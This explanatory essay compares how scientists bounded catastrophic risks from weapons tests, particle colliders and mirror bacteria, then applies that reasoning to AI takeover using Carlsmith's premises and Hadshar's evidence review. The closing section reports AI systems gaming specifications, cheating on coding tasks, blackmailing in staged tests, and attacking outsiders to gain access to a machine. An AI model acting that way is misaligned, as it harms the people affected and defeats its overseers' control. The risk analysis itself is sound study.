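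Konopinski, Marvin and Teller allowed a distant possibility that the air could burn in some less simple way, and they wanted further work because their argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They added that a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide disaster through its shock and radioactive contamination. That same year the physicist Percy Bridgman, worried about a planned underwater test, doubted that anyone had enough imagination to foresee what might happen in such new territory. His doubt applies to calculations too, since they cover only the possibilities somebody has thought of, as event trees do.

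In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated what it would take to ignite nuclear fusion in the oceans. They found that the water would need about 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it contains. Even then, igniting it would take a 20-million-megaton bomb. The largest bomb ever tested released about 50 megatons.

None of this work gave a probability. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the test if the chance of disaster had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds it hard to understand how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. When Kent asked about it, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top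 of his head". If the physics in LA-602 is right, the fire cannot spread, so any risk comes from the chance that the physicists made a mistake.

### An explosion twice as large as predicted

Eight years later, bomb designers at the same laboratory greatly underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb. The United States detonated the bomb at Bikini in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, in a test called Castle Bravo. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, its scientists had predicted 6 to 7 megatons, and the bomb released 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

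The usual explanation for the error is that the designers neglected a reaction in lithium-7, the more common of the two kinds of lithium in the fuel. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives this as an example of a model that left out something important. The explanation sounds plausible because between March and July 1954 physicists more than sextupled their estimate of how readily lithium-7 produces tritium, a fusion fuel.

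Bates and Chadwick (2024) say in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* that this explanation is false. Modern computer codes at Los Alamos, where they work, show that lithium-7 did not add very much to the explosion. A colleague at Livermore got similar results with that laboratory's own codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect other faults in the original calculation, perhaps in how it described materials under extreme conditions, and say that the real reason may never be fully understood.

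Expert physicists were wrong by a factor of two about a device they had designed, and many people, including some at Los Alamos, believed the wrong explanation for decades. An error of that size in the energy gain would have eliminated LA-602's narrowest margin. But the bomb designers needed an accurate number, while Konopinski, Marvin and Teller in LA-602 had the easier task of determining which of two rates was larger, and they had deliberately exaggerated the dangerous one.

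### Strange matter

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how the physicist Frank Wilczek added to public worry about the collider by writing that it might produce "strangelets", although he thought a disaster was "not plausible".

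A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the two kinds of quark in ordinary nuclei. A dangerous one would have a negative charge, so it would attract nuclei, which are positive. It would absorb them and grow, and might eventually consume the Earth. The laboratory asked Wilczek and three other physicists to review this and other fears. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, list four conditions for such a disaster:

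- Strange matter is stable in large amounts.
- Lumps small enough to come out of a collision last long enough to do harm.
- The collider can make one.
- Its most stable form has a negative charge.

They give theoretical reasons to think each of these unlikely. For example, strange quarks are heavier than up and down quarks, so strange matter should contain slightly fewer of them, which would give it a positive charge. A positively charged strangelet would repel nuclei and be harmless. But the equations for quarks are so hard to solve that nobody could say reliably whether strange matter is stable. Evidence that did not depend on solving them was therefore useful.

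### Collisions in nature

Cosmic rays are particles that travel through space, some with far more energy than any collider can give them. They have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years. If such collisions could start a catastrophe, they should have done so already.

This argument is strongest for vacuum decay, which would spread through space at the speed of light. Jaffe and colleagues estimate that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions between iron nuclei have happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. Experimenters expected RHIC to make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. Dividing the second number by the first gives an upper bound on the risk of about 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Gold nuclei are much rarer in space, so the bound for them is weaker, at 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

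The comparison has a flaw when applied to strangelets. Two beams in a collider meet head-on and can leave debris almost at rest. A cosmic ray that hits the Moon strikes a stationary target, so the debris keeps moving at nearly the speed of light. A fast strangelet would probably break up when it hit the next few nuclei in its path, but a slow one might come to rest intact and start to grow. The Moon could therefore have survived even if RHIC was dangerous.

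In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) close this loophole with a different natural experiment. Cosmic rays occasionally collide head-on in space, and any strangelets they made would be slow. These would drift in the gas between the stars until it formed new stars, which the strangelets would then consume. A star destroyed this way should look something like a supernova, and astronomers see only a few supernovae per thousand years in a galaxy like ours. From that rate, Dar and colleagues calculate that a collision at RHIC has less than a 1 in 10¹⁹ chance of making a dangerous strangelet, or at most a 2 in 100 million chance over ten years of collisions.

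Jaffe and colleagues point out a gap in even this bound. Strangelets that lasted longer than about a ten-millionth of a second but decayed before the gas formed stars could be dangerous at RHIC and leave no trace in the sky. The team does not find such strangelets believable. They write that "no limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions", and they base their conclusion mainly on theory.

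Even with the natural experiment, physicists needed theory to argue that collisions in space were similar enough to collisions in the machine, just as engineers need theory to trust wind tunnel results. But they needed less of it, because they no longer had to know whether strange matter was stable.

### Black holes and dead stars

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, raised a similar fear about black holes. According to Einstein's theory of gravity, the machine is far too weak to make one. In some speculative theories, however, space has extra dimensions and gravity is much stronger over very short distances, so the LHC might make microscopic black holes.

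Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculate that over 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have hit the Earth, equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. Across all the stars in the visible universe, the equivalent is about 10³¹ programmes. But the speed of the debris matters too, so counting collisions is not enough. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, work through the problem in steps, each assuming that the previous reassurance has failed.

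The first reassurance is that a microscopic black hole should evaporate almost instantly by giving off the radiation Hawking predicted. The next step is to assume that it doesn't evaporate.

Most of these black holes would start with an electric charge, because they would form from charged quarks. The Earth would stop many of the charged ones that cosmic rays make, and the Sun would stop the heavier ones. Since both still exist, charged black holes must be harmless. This argument doesn't cover black holes that lose their charge, but they would lose it through a quantum process very similar to evaporation. If physicists are wrong about the principles behind evaporation, they are probably wrong about this process too, and the black holes would keep their charge. The argument from the survival of the Earth and Sun is therefore especially likely to hold if those principles are wrong and black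 holes don't evaporate.

Giddings and Mangano then suppose that black holes neither evaporate nor keep their charge. Cosmic rays would make neutral black holes that pass straight through the Earth and the Sun, but the LHC might make slower ones that stay in the Earth. The survival of the Earth and the Sun would therefore not show that black holes from the LHC are harmless. Giddings and Mangano turn instead to white dwarfs, which are dead stars with about as much mass as the Sun in a ball the size of the Earth. A white dwarf is dense enough to stop a neutral black hole, which would then absorb the star from inside.

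A black hole grows faster if gravity changes from its stronger form to its ordinary one at a longer distance.

| Distance at which gravity becomes ordinary | Effect on the Earth | Effect on white dwarfs |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.5 nanometres | Too slow to matter before the Sun dies | Not needed for the argument |
| 1.5 to 20 nanometres | Too slow to matter before the Sun dies | Black holes would already have destroyed old ones |
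| More than 20 nanometres | Could destroy the Earth early | Black holes would already have destroyed old ones |

Astronomers can see white dwarfs more than a billion years old. In one of the most dangerous versions, no white dwarf about as heavy as the Sun could have lasted more than a few thousand years. The bottom two rows therefore cannot describe the real world, and in the top row the Earth is safe. To make the argument stronger, Giddings and Mangano assume that black holes grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in the stars.

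They add a separate check from neutron stars, which are denser still. Strong magnetic fields around these stars slow down incoming cosmic rays, so the check uses neutron stars with an ordinary companion star. Cosmic rays can make black holes in the companion, and some of these would fly on into the neutron star. They conclude that there is "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

The argument is impressive, but CERN gave its assurances before parts of it were worked out. A CERN panel had already found no conceivable threat in 2003, and Ellis and colleagues say physicists worked out the effect of the debris's speed in detail only later. Four of the five members of the 2008 group, including Mangano, worked at CERN, so the two 2008 papers should not count as two independent opinions. Their lack of independence is no reason to think the calculation is wrong, since any physicist can check it.

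### A bound is not an estimate

Kent mainly objects to how physicists described the numbers for RHIC. Dar and colleagues' figure of 2 in 100 million is an upper bound, like the limits that the rule of three gives. Kent points out that if current theory is correct, the true risk is exactly zero.

A bound can reassure people by itself only if they would accept a risk that high. The world had about six billion people at the time, so the expected number of deaths at the bound was

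2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120

Kent doubts that the government would have allowed the experiment if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The most cautious of Jaffe and colleagues' bounds, 1 in 100,000, allows an expected 60,000 deaths. In the first version of their review, this bound was about 1 in 10,000, and they described it as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew that description after Kent criticized it, but he says he knew of no effort by Brookhaven to get approval again based on the revised case.

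Dar and colleagues also wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their bound allows a risk of 2 in a billion each year. Over 500 million years, that adds up to a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth, so the bound does not support their claim.

Kent also found a weakness in the bounds based on the Moon's survival. Jaffe and colleagues set their upper limit on the danger at the level where cosmic rays would have produced an average of one dangerous strangelet on the Moon during its lifetime. At that level, the Moon would still have had a 37 percent chance of surviving. The 95 percent standard behind the rule of three would make the bounds three times as high.

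Kent used British rules for nuclear waste to suggest what a reassuring bound would be. The rules require planners to keep reducing the risk until the people most exposed face less than a one in a million chance of serious harm per year. If an accident at that level of risk would kill about five people, applying the same standard to one that would kill everyone on Earth requires a risk far below 1 in 10¹⁵ per year. Álvaro De Rújula, who led CERN's panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. But multiplying a probability by the number of people affected is ordinary practice in judging risks, and De Rújula's bound looks comforting mainly because it leaves out the number of people.

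Kent's objection applies only to people who rely on the bounds alone. He did not dispute the theoretical case against strangelets. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000), he described further ways the bounds might fail but said these did not affect the theory.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

If the theory is right, the risk from a collider is extremely small. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. Ord and colleagues explain that nobody should adopt such a figure as their own estimate, because it is the probability of disaster if the expert's argument is sound, and experts sometimes make mistakes.

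Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen in two ways that exclude each other, either with the argument sound or with it flawed, so the total probability is the sum of the two:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Applying this to both terms gives

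P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong the risk is 1 in 10,000. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷

This is about 1 in 10 million, or 100 times the figure in the report. Almost all of this risk comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. Imagine ten billion experiments, each with a safety argument like this one. Ten million of the arguments are flawed, and 1,000 of those experiments end in catastrophe. The other 9.99 billion arguments are sound, and only about 10 of those experiments end in catastrophe. If the report had given 10⁻⁴⁰ instead of 10⁻⁹, the total would still be about 1 in 10 million. Once a calculated risk is that low, people can learn more by looking for mistakes in the argument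 than by making the number smaller.

Ord and colleagues look for mistakes in the theory, the model and the calculation. The theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity was warming it. The model may leave out something the theory would have included. Or someone may make a mistake in the calculation. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones.

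How often this happens is hard to measure. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Dar and colleagues' argument has around 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed. Careful critics also make mistakes. In 2015 Kent corrected his own paper, which had given one of the bounds he was criticizing as twice its actual value.

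The most important figure in the formula, and the hardest to estimate, is the risk if the safety argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 in their example and get a total risk of about one in a million, but they admit that nobody really knows what the figure should be for the LHC. A flaw in a safety argument does not make an experiment dangerous, so if the argument fails, people should go back to the risk they would have estimated without it. That risk may still be tiny for a disaster that needs several unlikely things to be true.

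Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning would not forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. They also accept that their own argument might be flawed, and their use of the lithium-7 story supports this. But they calculate that even a 90 percent chance of being wrong would lower their estimate only from 1 in a million to about 1 in 10 million, which is still 100 times the report's figure.

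A second argument helps if it still works when the first one fails. Suppose that in the worked example an argument from cosmic rays serves as a backup, and has a 1 in 100 chance of failing if the theory is wrong. If the risk is still 1 in 10,000 when both have failed, the part of the total risk that comes from mistakes falls from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion. The survival of old white dwarfs is valuable evidence because it puts a limit on the risk from black holes even if physicists are wrong about evaporation.

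Ord and colleagues recognized that Giddings and Mangano's case was stronger for being built this way, but thought the LHC's safety report should not settle the question. They wanted a group that included people from outside physics to estimate the chance of a flaw. The LHC has since run for years without harm, but this is little evidence of who was right, because people would almost certainly have seen the same thing even if the risk had been 1 in 1,000.

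### What AI lacks by comparison

Physicists had an accepted theory for judging these dangers. Konopinski and his colleagues did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, but they could calculate a rate that was almost certainly too high and show that even this was not enough to ignite the atmosphere. AI researchers have no theory that gives a comparable upper limit on how strongly a trained system might pursue an unwanted goal, or on what it could do with superhuman intelligence. Even though a company can read every number inside its own language model and knows exactly how the computer combines them, nobody can derive from this how the model will behave in a new situation.

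AI also lacks a natural experiment. Collisions like the LHC's had occurred in nature in enormous numbers before CERN produced any, but no superintelligent machine is known to have existed anywhere. The nearest case is probably human evolution, which produced a species clever enough to dominate much stronger animals. That is some evidence that intelligence brings power. But it is a single case, and natural selection is very different from training, so we can learn little from it about whether people could train a superintelligence to be safe.

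Without a theory or a natural experiment, estimates of the danger rest mostly on judgment. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this is a difference of degree, because people managing risks often have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities from experts, and cannot avoid a choice by waiting for better ones. It also notes that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". The dispute about AI therefore differs from the one about colliders, where everyone calculated a tiny probability and the question was whether to believe it.

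The correction for flawed arguments still applies to AI, where it makes both very high and very low risk estimates less extreme. Suppose a pessimist's argument puts the chance of catastrophe at 90 percent, but the argument has an even chance of being wrong, in which case the risk is 10 percent. The pessimist's estimate should then be 50 percent. An optimist whose argument puts the risk at one in a million should estimate about 1 in 200 if the argument has a 1 in 10 chance of being wrong and the risk would then be 5 percent. Both results depend heavily on the risk that remains if the argument fails. For colliders, physicists could put an upper limit on that risk by looking at the Moon and old stars, but nobody has found comparable evidence for AI.

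## Mirror life: a hazard judged before anyone could build it

Mirror bacteria are hypothetical microbes whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. Biologists have no natural experiment for checking how dangerous they would be, as physicists did when they looked at old stars to check their fears about colliders. In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), a summary of a longer technical report. They wrote that they could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, and recommended that nobody create such a bacterium.

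### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands, a property called chirality. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed units. Handedness matters because molecules in the body often have to fit together, and a mirror-image molecule may not fit, just as a left-handed glove does not fit a right hand. For example, one form of the molecule carvone smells of spearmint, and its mirror image smells of caraway.

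The laws of chemistry are practically the same for a molecule and its reflection, so if someone replaced every molecule in a bacterium with its mirror image, the parts should still work together. Adamala and colleagues expect such a bacterium to be as robust as the strain its makers copied, provided it has food it can use. This is the firmest part of their argument, and chemists have partly tested it. They have already made mirror enzymes that copy mirror genetic material, according to *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board.

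Evolution works in small steps and could not have reversed all of a cell's molecules at once, so the long survival of life on Earth is no evidence that mirror bacteria would be harmless. But a laboratory might one day make a mirror bacterium if it had mirror versions of all the necessary parts and a way to assemble nonliving parts into a living cell. Nobody has either yet. One of the hardest parts to make is the ribosome, which assembles proteins and itself contains more than 50 of them. RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (November 2026) puts the creation of mirror life 10 to 30 years away. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* (2025) puts the likely cost at about half a billion dollars.

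### Food and natural enemies

To cause a global disaster, a mirror bacterium would have to find food outside the laboratory, survive its natural enemies, multiply inside animals and plants, and spread. Scientists have evidence on these steps from ordinary bacteria and from single mirror molecules.

A mirror bacterium could not digest much of what other bacteria eat, because most of that food is chiral. But in experiments, many ordinary bacteria, including the gut bacterium *E. coli*, grow well on nutrients that have no handedness. By symmetry, their mirror versions should do the same. Adamala and colleagues infer that soil, water and animals' bodies contain enough of these nutrients for mirror bacteria to grow. They add that engineers could give a mirror bacterium the means to digest ordinary glucose.

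Uzoigwe (2025), in *Reflecting on chiral chimeric cancer and microbes*, argues that mirror organisms would face "almost insuperable disadvantages". One is that their machinery for making ATP, the molecule that carries energy around a cell, would break it down instead. This is doubtful because a machine whose parts are all reversed should do the same job, just as a clock seen in a mirror still keeps time. Uzoigwe's more serious objection is that ordinary bacteria would outcompete the mirror ones.

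The result of that competition would depend on how often each kind dies as well as on how well it grows. Suppose two strains live on the same limited nutrient. Let α be how efficiently a strain turns the nutrient into growth, and δ its death rate. The established strain eats until its growth only just balances its deaths, which leaves an amount δ/α of the nutrient. A mirror strain can increase on what is left if

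α(mirror) / δ(mirror) > α(ordinary) / δ(ordinary)

If the mirror strain grew half as efficiently as the natural strain but died a third as often, its ratio of growth efficiency to death rate would be 1.5 times as high, and it would outcompete the natural strain. Those figures are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones without a mirror bacterium.

Viruses would probably kill fewer mirror bacteria than ordinary ones. Phages, the viruses that attack bacteria, reproduce by getting a bacterium to copy their genes. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the record of a September 2025 workshop, explains that the natural enzymes that copy DNA work only on its right-handed form. A mirror bacterium's enzymes would work only on the left-handed form, so they could not copy an ordinary phage's genes. Single-celled predators might swallow a mirror bacterium and fail to digest it,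 but workshop participants listed this among the open questions.

### The disputed step

Human survival would depend most on whether the immune system could stop mirror bacteria, and scientists disagree about this more than about phages. Immune cells detect bacteria with receptors that fit particular bacterial molecules, nearly all of which are chiral. They also cut up foreign proteins and display the fragments, which helps the body produce antibodies. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably trigger antibodies. Drug companies want mirror proteins partly because these properties make them last longer in the body. Adamala and colleagues infer that a whole mirror bacterium would evade many of the body's defences.

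David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, thinks the evidence for this is weak. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), he notes that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. The anthrax bacterium provides a partial natural test, because it has a coating of right-handed glutamic acid. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* describes a vaccine based on this coating that produced antibodies against it, but without help from T cells, the immune cells that normally strengthen such a response. The paper concludes that mammals would not be completely defenceless, but that relying on this kind of response to survive would be far from ideal.

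Other defences might work too. *Microbial Primer*, a 2026 introduction to mirror bacteria, mentions some that punch holes in bacteria or mark them for destruction regardless of handedness. It is unclear what would activate these defences if the receptors failed to detect an infection. The experiments so far also used single molecules, whereas a living bacterium would present the immune system with thousands of different ones and keep multiplying.

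The next inference is that an infection would be deadly. Ordinary bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system kills them. Mirror bacteria should get in the same way. Uzoigwe objects that the molecules they use to attack a host would have the wrong handedness. Adamala and colleagues had argued that a bacterium might not need such molecules if the host barely resisted. Medical experience lends this argument some support, because people with severely weakened immune systems can die from microbes that are harmless to almost everyone else.

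No experiment has tested whether mirror bacteria would spread around the world. Adamala and colleagues argue that they could, citing invasive species with few predators and the fact that animals carry bacteria from place to place. They also expect mirror bacteria to evolve as they spread, but they give no probabilities. Michael Kay, one of the 38 co-authors, said there was not enough information for a definitive estimate, according to IFLScience.

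### Whether people could stop it

Perrin argues that several common antibiotics do not depend on chirality, and that chemists could fairly easily make mirror versions of others. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) accepts that a few existing antibiotics should work and that scientists could develop new ones. Computer simulations in *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* suggest that many other existing antibiotics would bind poorly to their targets in mirror bacteria. But even excellent drugs would protect only the people and farm animals that received them, and nobody could treat every wild plant and animal.

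People might release mirror phages to attack mirror bacteria. The technical report, which Micah Hanks quotes in The Debrief, concludes that the phages could reduce the bacteria's numbers but would have "little realistic prospect" of preventing the harm. Makers could also design a mirror bacterium to need a nutrient found only in laboratories, but it might evolve a way around that need, and someone else could deliberately remove the safeguard.

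If the biology is right, these difficulties would make mirror life a one-shot problem. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) warns that there are few reliable early signs, and that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

### Why would-be builders changed their minds

Scientists had raised the danger long before 2024. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) describes a group's 1992 warning in *Science* that mirror organisms would have "built-in immunity to attack from normal life". Yet in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million to teams at the University of California, San Diego, and Yale. The teams aimed "to design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells" (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Public funders in China and Europe supported related work.

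Some of the 38 had hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most had doubted they could pose a major risk. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, was trying to build a mirror cell until she studied the dangers in detail, according to an article republished by GMWatch. The group combined synthetic biologists with immunologists, ecologists and plant scientists. The danger depends on what happens after a mirror cell leaves the laboratory, which people trying to build one have little professional reason to study.

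Researchers who give up their own project have no obvious motive to exaggerate its dangers. But everyone who signed the warning agreed with it, so the number of signatures does not show how many other experts would find the same evidence convincing. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) notes that philanthropies and networks linked to concern about existential risk have been associated with the recent campaign. The fund that some of the authors set up also asked the National Academies to hold the 2025 workshop, where they met more doubt. One speaker concluded that "significant evidence to inform threat assessments is lacking", and the participants reached no consensus.

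Researchers can safely gather some of that evidence without creating mirror life. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is offering grants for experiments on how the immune system responds to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would work. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, who works there, told Ireland that the immune question should not be hard to check with a laboratory and funding. If immune cells responded strongly to a wide range of mirror bacterial molecules, the case for the warning would be much weaker.

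### What institutions had decided by late 2026

Most institutions that took a position opposed creating mirror life, but they chose different ways of discouraging it.

| Body | Position |
|---|---|
| Several American research funders | They will not fund work aimed at creating mirror life |
| UK Research and Innovation, a public funder | It added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse |
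| Signatories at the 2025 Spirit of Asilomar conference on biotechnology | Nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks |
| UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | It recommended a precautionary global moratorium |
| UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board | It wants a global forum to define limits on research |
| WHO | It is following the science and directs governments to its existing guidance on risky research |
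| US National Academies | They held a workshop but made no recommendation |

None of these positions is a binding international ban. In July 2026, BBC Science Focus described a ban through the Biological Weapons Convention as one of several ideas under consideration. That month, Kalra and colleagues urged the United States to commit to never developing mirror life, even if it suspected another country of developing it.

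The main practical dispute is about how much useful research to restrict. Adamala and colleagues want no new limits on most work with mirror molecules, but would stop people from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. A mirror ribosome is a harder case because it could make mirror drugs easier to manufacture but would also be a major step towards a living cell. Fady would prefer that nobody made one, though he could accept one that was never put into a cell. Some speakers at the National Academies workshop thought the ribosome might be the right place to stop, while others emphasized the technical obstacles that would remain after it. Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38 and a co-founder of a company that works on mirror proteins, wants a limit well short of a living bacterium, because even a small violation of a limit set closer to that point could be disastrous.

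### What carries over to AI

The warning about mirror life was persuasive partly because biologists could derive important steps in the argument from well-tested chemistry. They can be confident that ordinary phages could not reproduce in a mirror bacterium, although nobody has tested this. AI researchers have no similarly well-tested theory to reason from.

Biologists can also test harmless parts of a mirror organism, such as its proteins, which cannot reproduce. Unlike an AI model, a mirror protein cannot detect a test and behave differently.

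Experts are also more openly divided about AI than about mirror life. Some prominent AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have warned about the technology they helped to create, as Adamala did. Others, such as Yann LeCun, think fears of extinction are misplaced. Some scientists also doubt that mirror life would be catastrophic, but even they may see little reason to build it.

That last difference affects how much the agreement against mirror life can prove. Oehm considers the debate easier than those about other technologies because the useful mirror molecules are not very dangerous, and people would lose little by giving up the mirror bacteria, which are. People may therefore support a ban on the bacteria even if they think a catastrophe is unlikely. With AI, the ability to plan and act independently is a large part of what companies want to sell and also what would make a hostile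 system dangerous.

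## Evidence for single steps and evidence for the whole scenario

An AI takeover would require several steps, and people could observe some of them years before the last. Companies might build systems capable of planning a takeover, for example, or researchers might catch a system deceiving its users. Some of these observations must make a catastrophe more likely, but others can make it less likely even though they are good evidence that an AI system has the wrong goals.

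### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the argument for catastrophe into six premises and gives each a probability. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at something that brings power, such as research, hacking or persuasion. The systems also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see how power would help them. Money, computers and not being switched off would help with almost any goal, so such a system would have a reason to seek power even if nobody had given it that aim. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.

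Carlsmith asked what would happen by 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live that long. The last two columns of the table follow from his figures.

| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Probability that all premises so far are true | Chance of catastrophe if all premises so far come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65 percent | 65 percent | 8 percent |
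| People have strong incentives to build them | 80 percent | 52 percent | 10 percent |
| Systems that will not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40 percent | 21 percent | 25 percent |
| Some systems in use do seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65 percent | 14 percent | 38 percent |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40 percent | 5.4 percent | 95 percent |
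| This is an existential catastrophe | 95 percent | 5.1 percent | 100 percent |

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, as in the event trees that reactor engineers use. If S₁, S₂ and so on are the steps and W is the whole scenario, then

P(W) = P(S₁) × P(S₂|S₁) × P(S₃|S₁ and S₂) × …

and the six figures multiply to about 5 percent. Long chains often combine fairly plausible steps into an unlikely whole. Six steps with a probability of 80 percent each give only 26 percent, and to reach 80 percent overall, each step would need a probability of more than 96 percent.

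Carlsmith warned readers not to rely much on his total. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. By March 2022 he had raised his figures, especially for the second to fifth premises, and put the total somewhere above 10 percent (*Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*). He didn't give new figures for each premise, but the changes need not have been large. Raising the second premise to 95 percent, the third and fifth to 48 percent, and the fourth to 77 percent would double the original total.

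### The evidence for each step in 2023

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) examines the middle of this chain, where AI systems acquire the wrong goals and then seek power. Hadshar reviewed the literature, built a database of examples, and interviewed six researchers who worked on existential risk from AI, but no sceptics.

Hadshar found strong evidence that AI systems do what their designers literally asked for instead of what the designers wanted, which researchers call specification gaming. OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for hitting targets along the course. The agent went round in circles, crashing and catching fire, instead of finishing the race, because that earned more points. A similar fault caused real harm in a healthcare program that used patients' expected costs to judge how ill they were. Less money had been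 available for the care of Black patients, so the program rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. None of the cases she found was catastrophic, but one experiment suggested that more capable agents stray further from what their designers want, sometimes suddenly.

A system can also learn a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. This is called goal misgeneralization, and Hadshar found the evidence for it weak. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. All her examples came from demonstrations like this, and nobody could tell what goals, if any, the systems had learned. She also pointed out that a system with a badly wrong goal may be bad at its job. A program that has learned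 to call a tumour malignant when there is a ruler in the photograph will misdiagnose patients, and hospitals are unlikely to keep using it.

The theoretical evidence for power-seeking was much stronger than the observational evidence. Alexander Turner and colleagues had proved that, in a standard mathematical model of decision-making, the best policy for most goals is to keep many options open. But Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* argues that such proofs do not establish the kind of power-seeking that the argument for catastrophe needs. An AI system could keep its options open without disempowering humanity. Hadshar found no convincing example of an AI system seeking power in the real world. Language models had produced text expressing a desire for resources or for avoiding shutdown, but this might have been a repetition of the sort of thing people write about AI.

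Hadshar called the evidence as a whole "concerning but inconclusive". Several researchers she interviewed said that observations of existing systems were only a small part of their reasons for concern. Their position was consistent, because they did not expect such weak systems to seek power. Suppose power-seeking had a 5 percent chance of appearing in early systems if the pessimists were right, and a 0.1 percent chance if they were wrong. Not seeing it would hardly favour either side, but seeing it would be strong evidence for the pessimists, because it would be 50 times as likely if they were right.

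### What people have observed since

By late 2026 the first two premises were close to settled. Companies sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and compete to make them more capable.

There is also better evidence of wrong goals, including the cheating on coding tasks and the blackmail in Anthropic's staged tests. The blackmail came from a much more capable system than the one in the cheese experiment, but it resembles that experiment because safety training that had worked for a chatbot did not carry over to an agent. It is unclear whether the model had learned a wrong goal or only a habit that failed in the new setting.

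Hadshar's finding that there were no real examples of power-seeking also needs revising. When Claude Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in July 2026, it was trying to gain access to a machine so that it could complete its task. Instrumental convergence predicts this kind of power-seeking. The attack gives less support to the prediction of lasting danger, because the model was not trying to gain control over people or to keep control after finishing the task.

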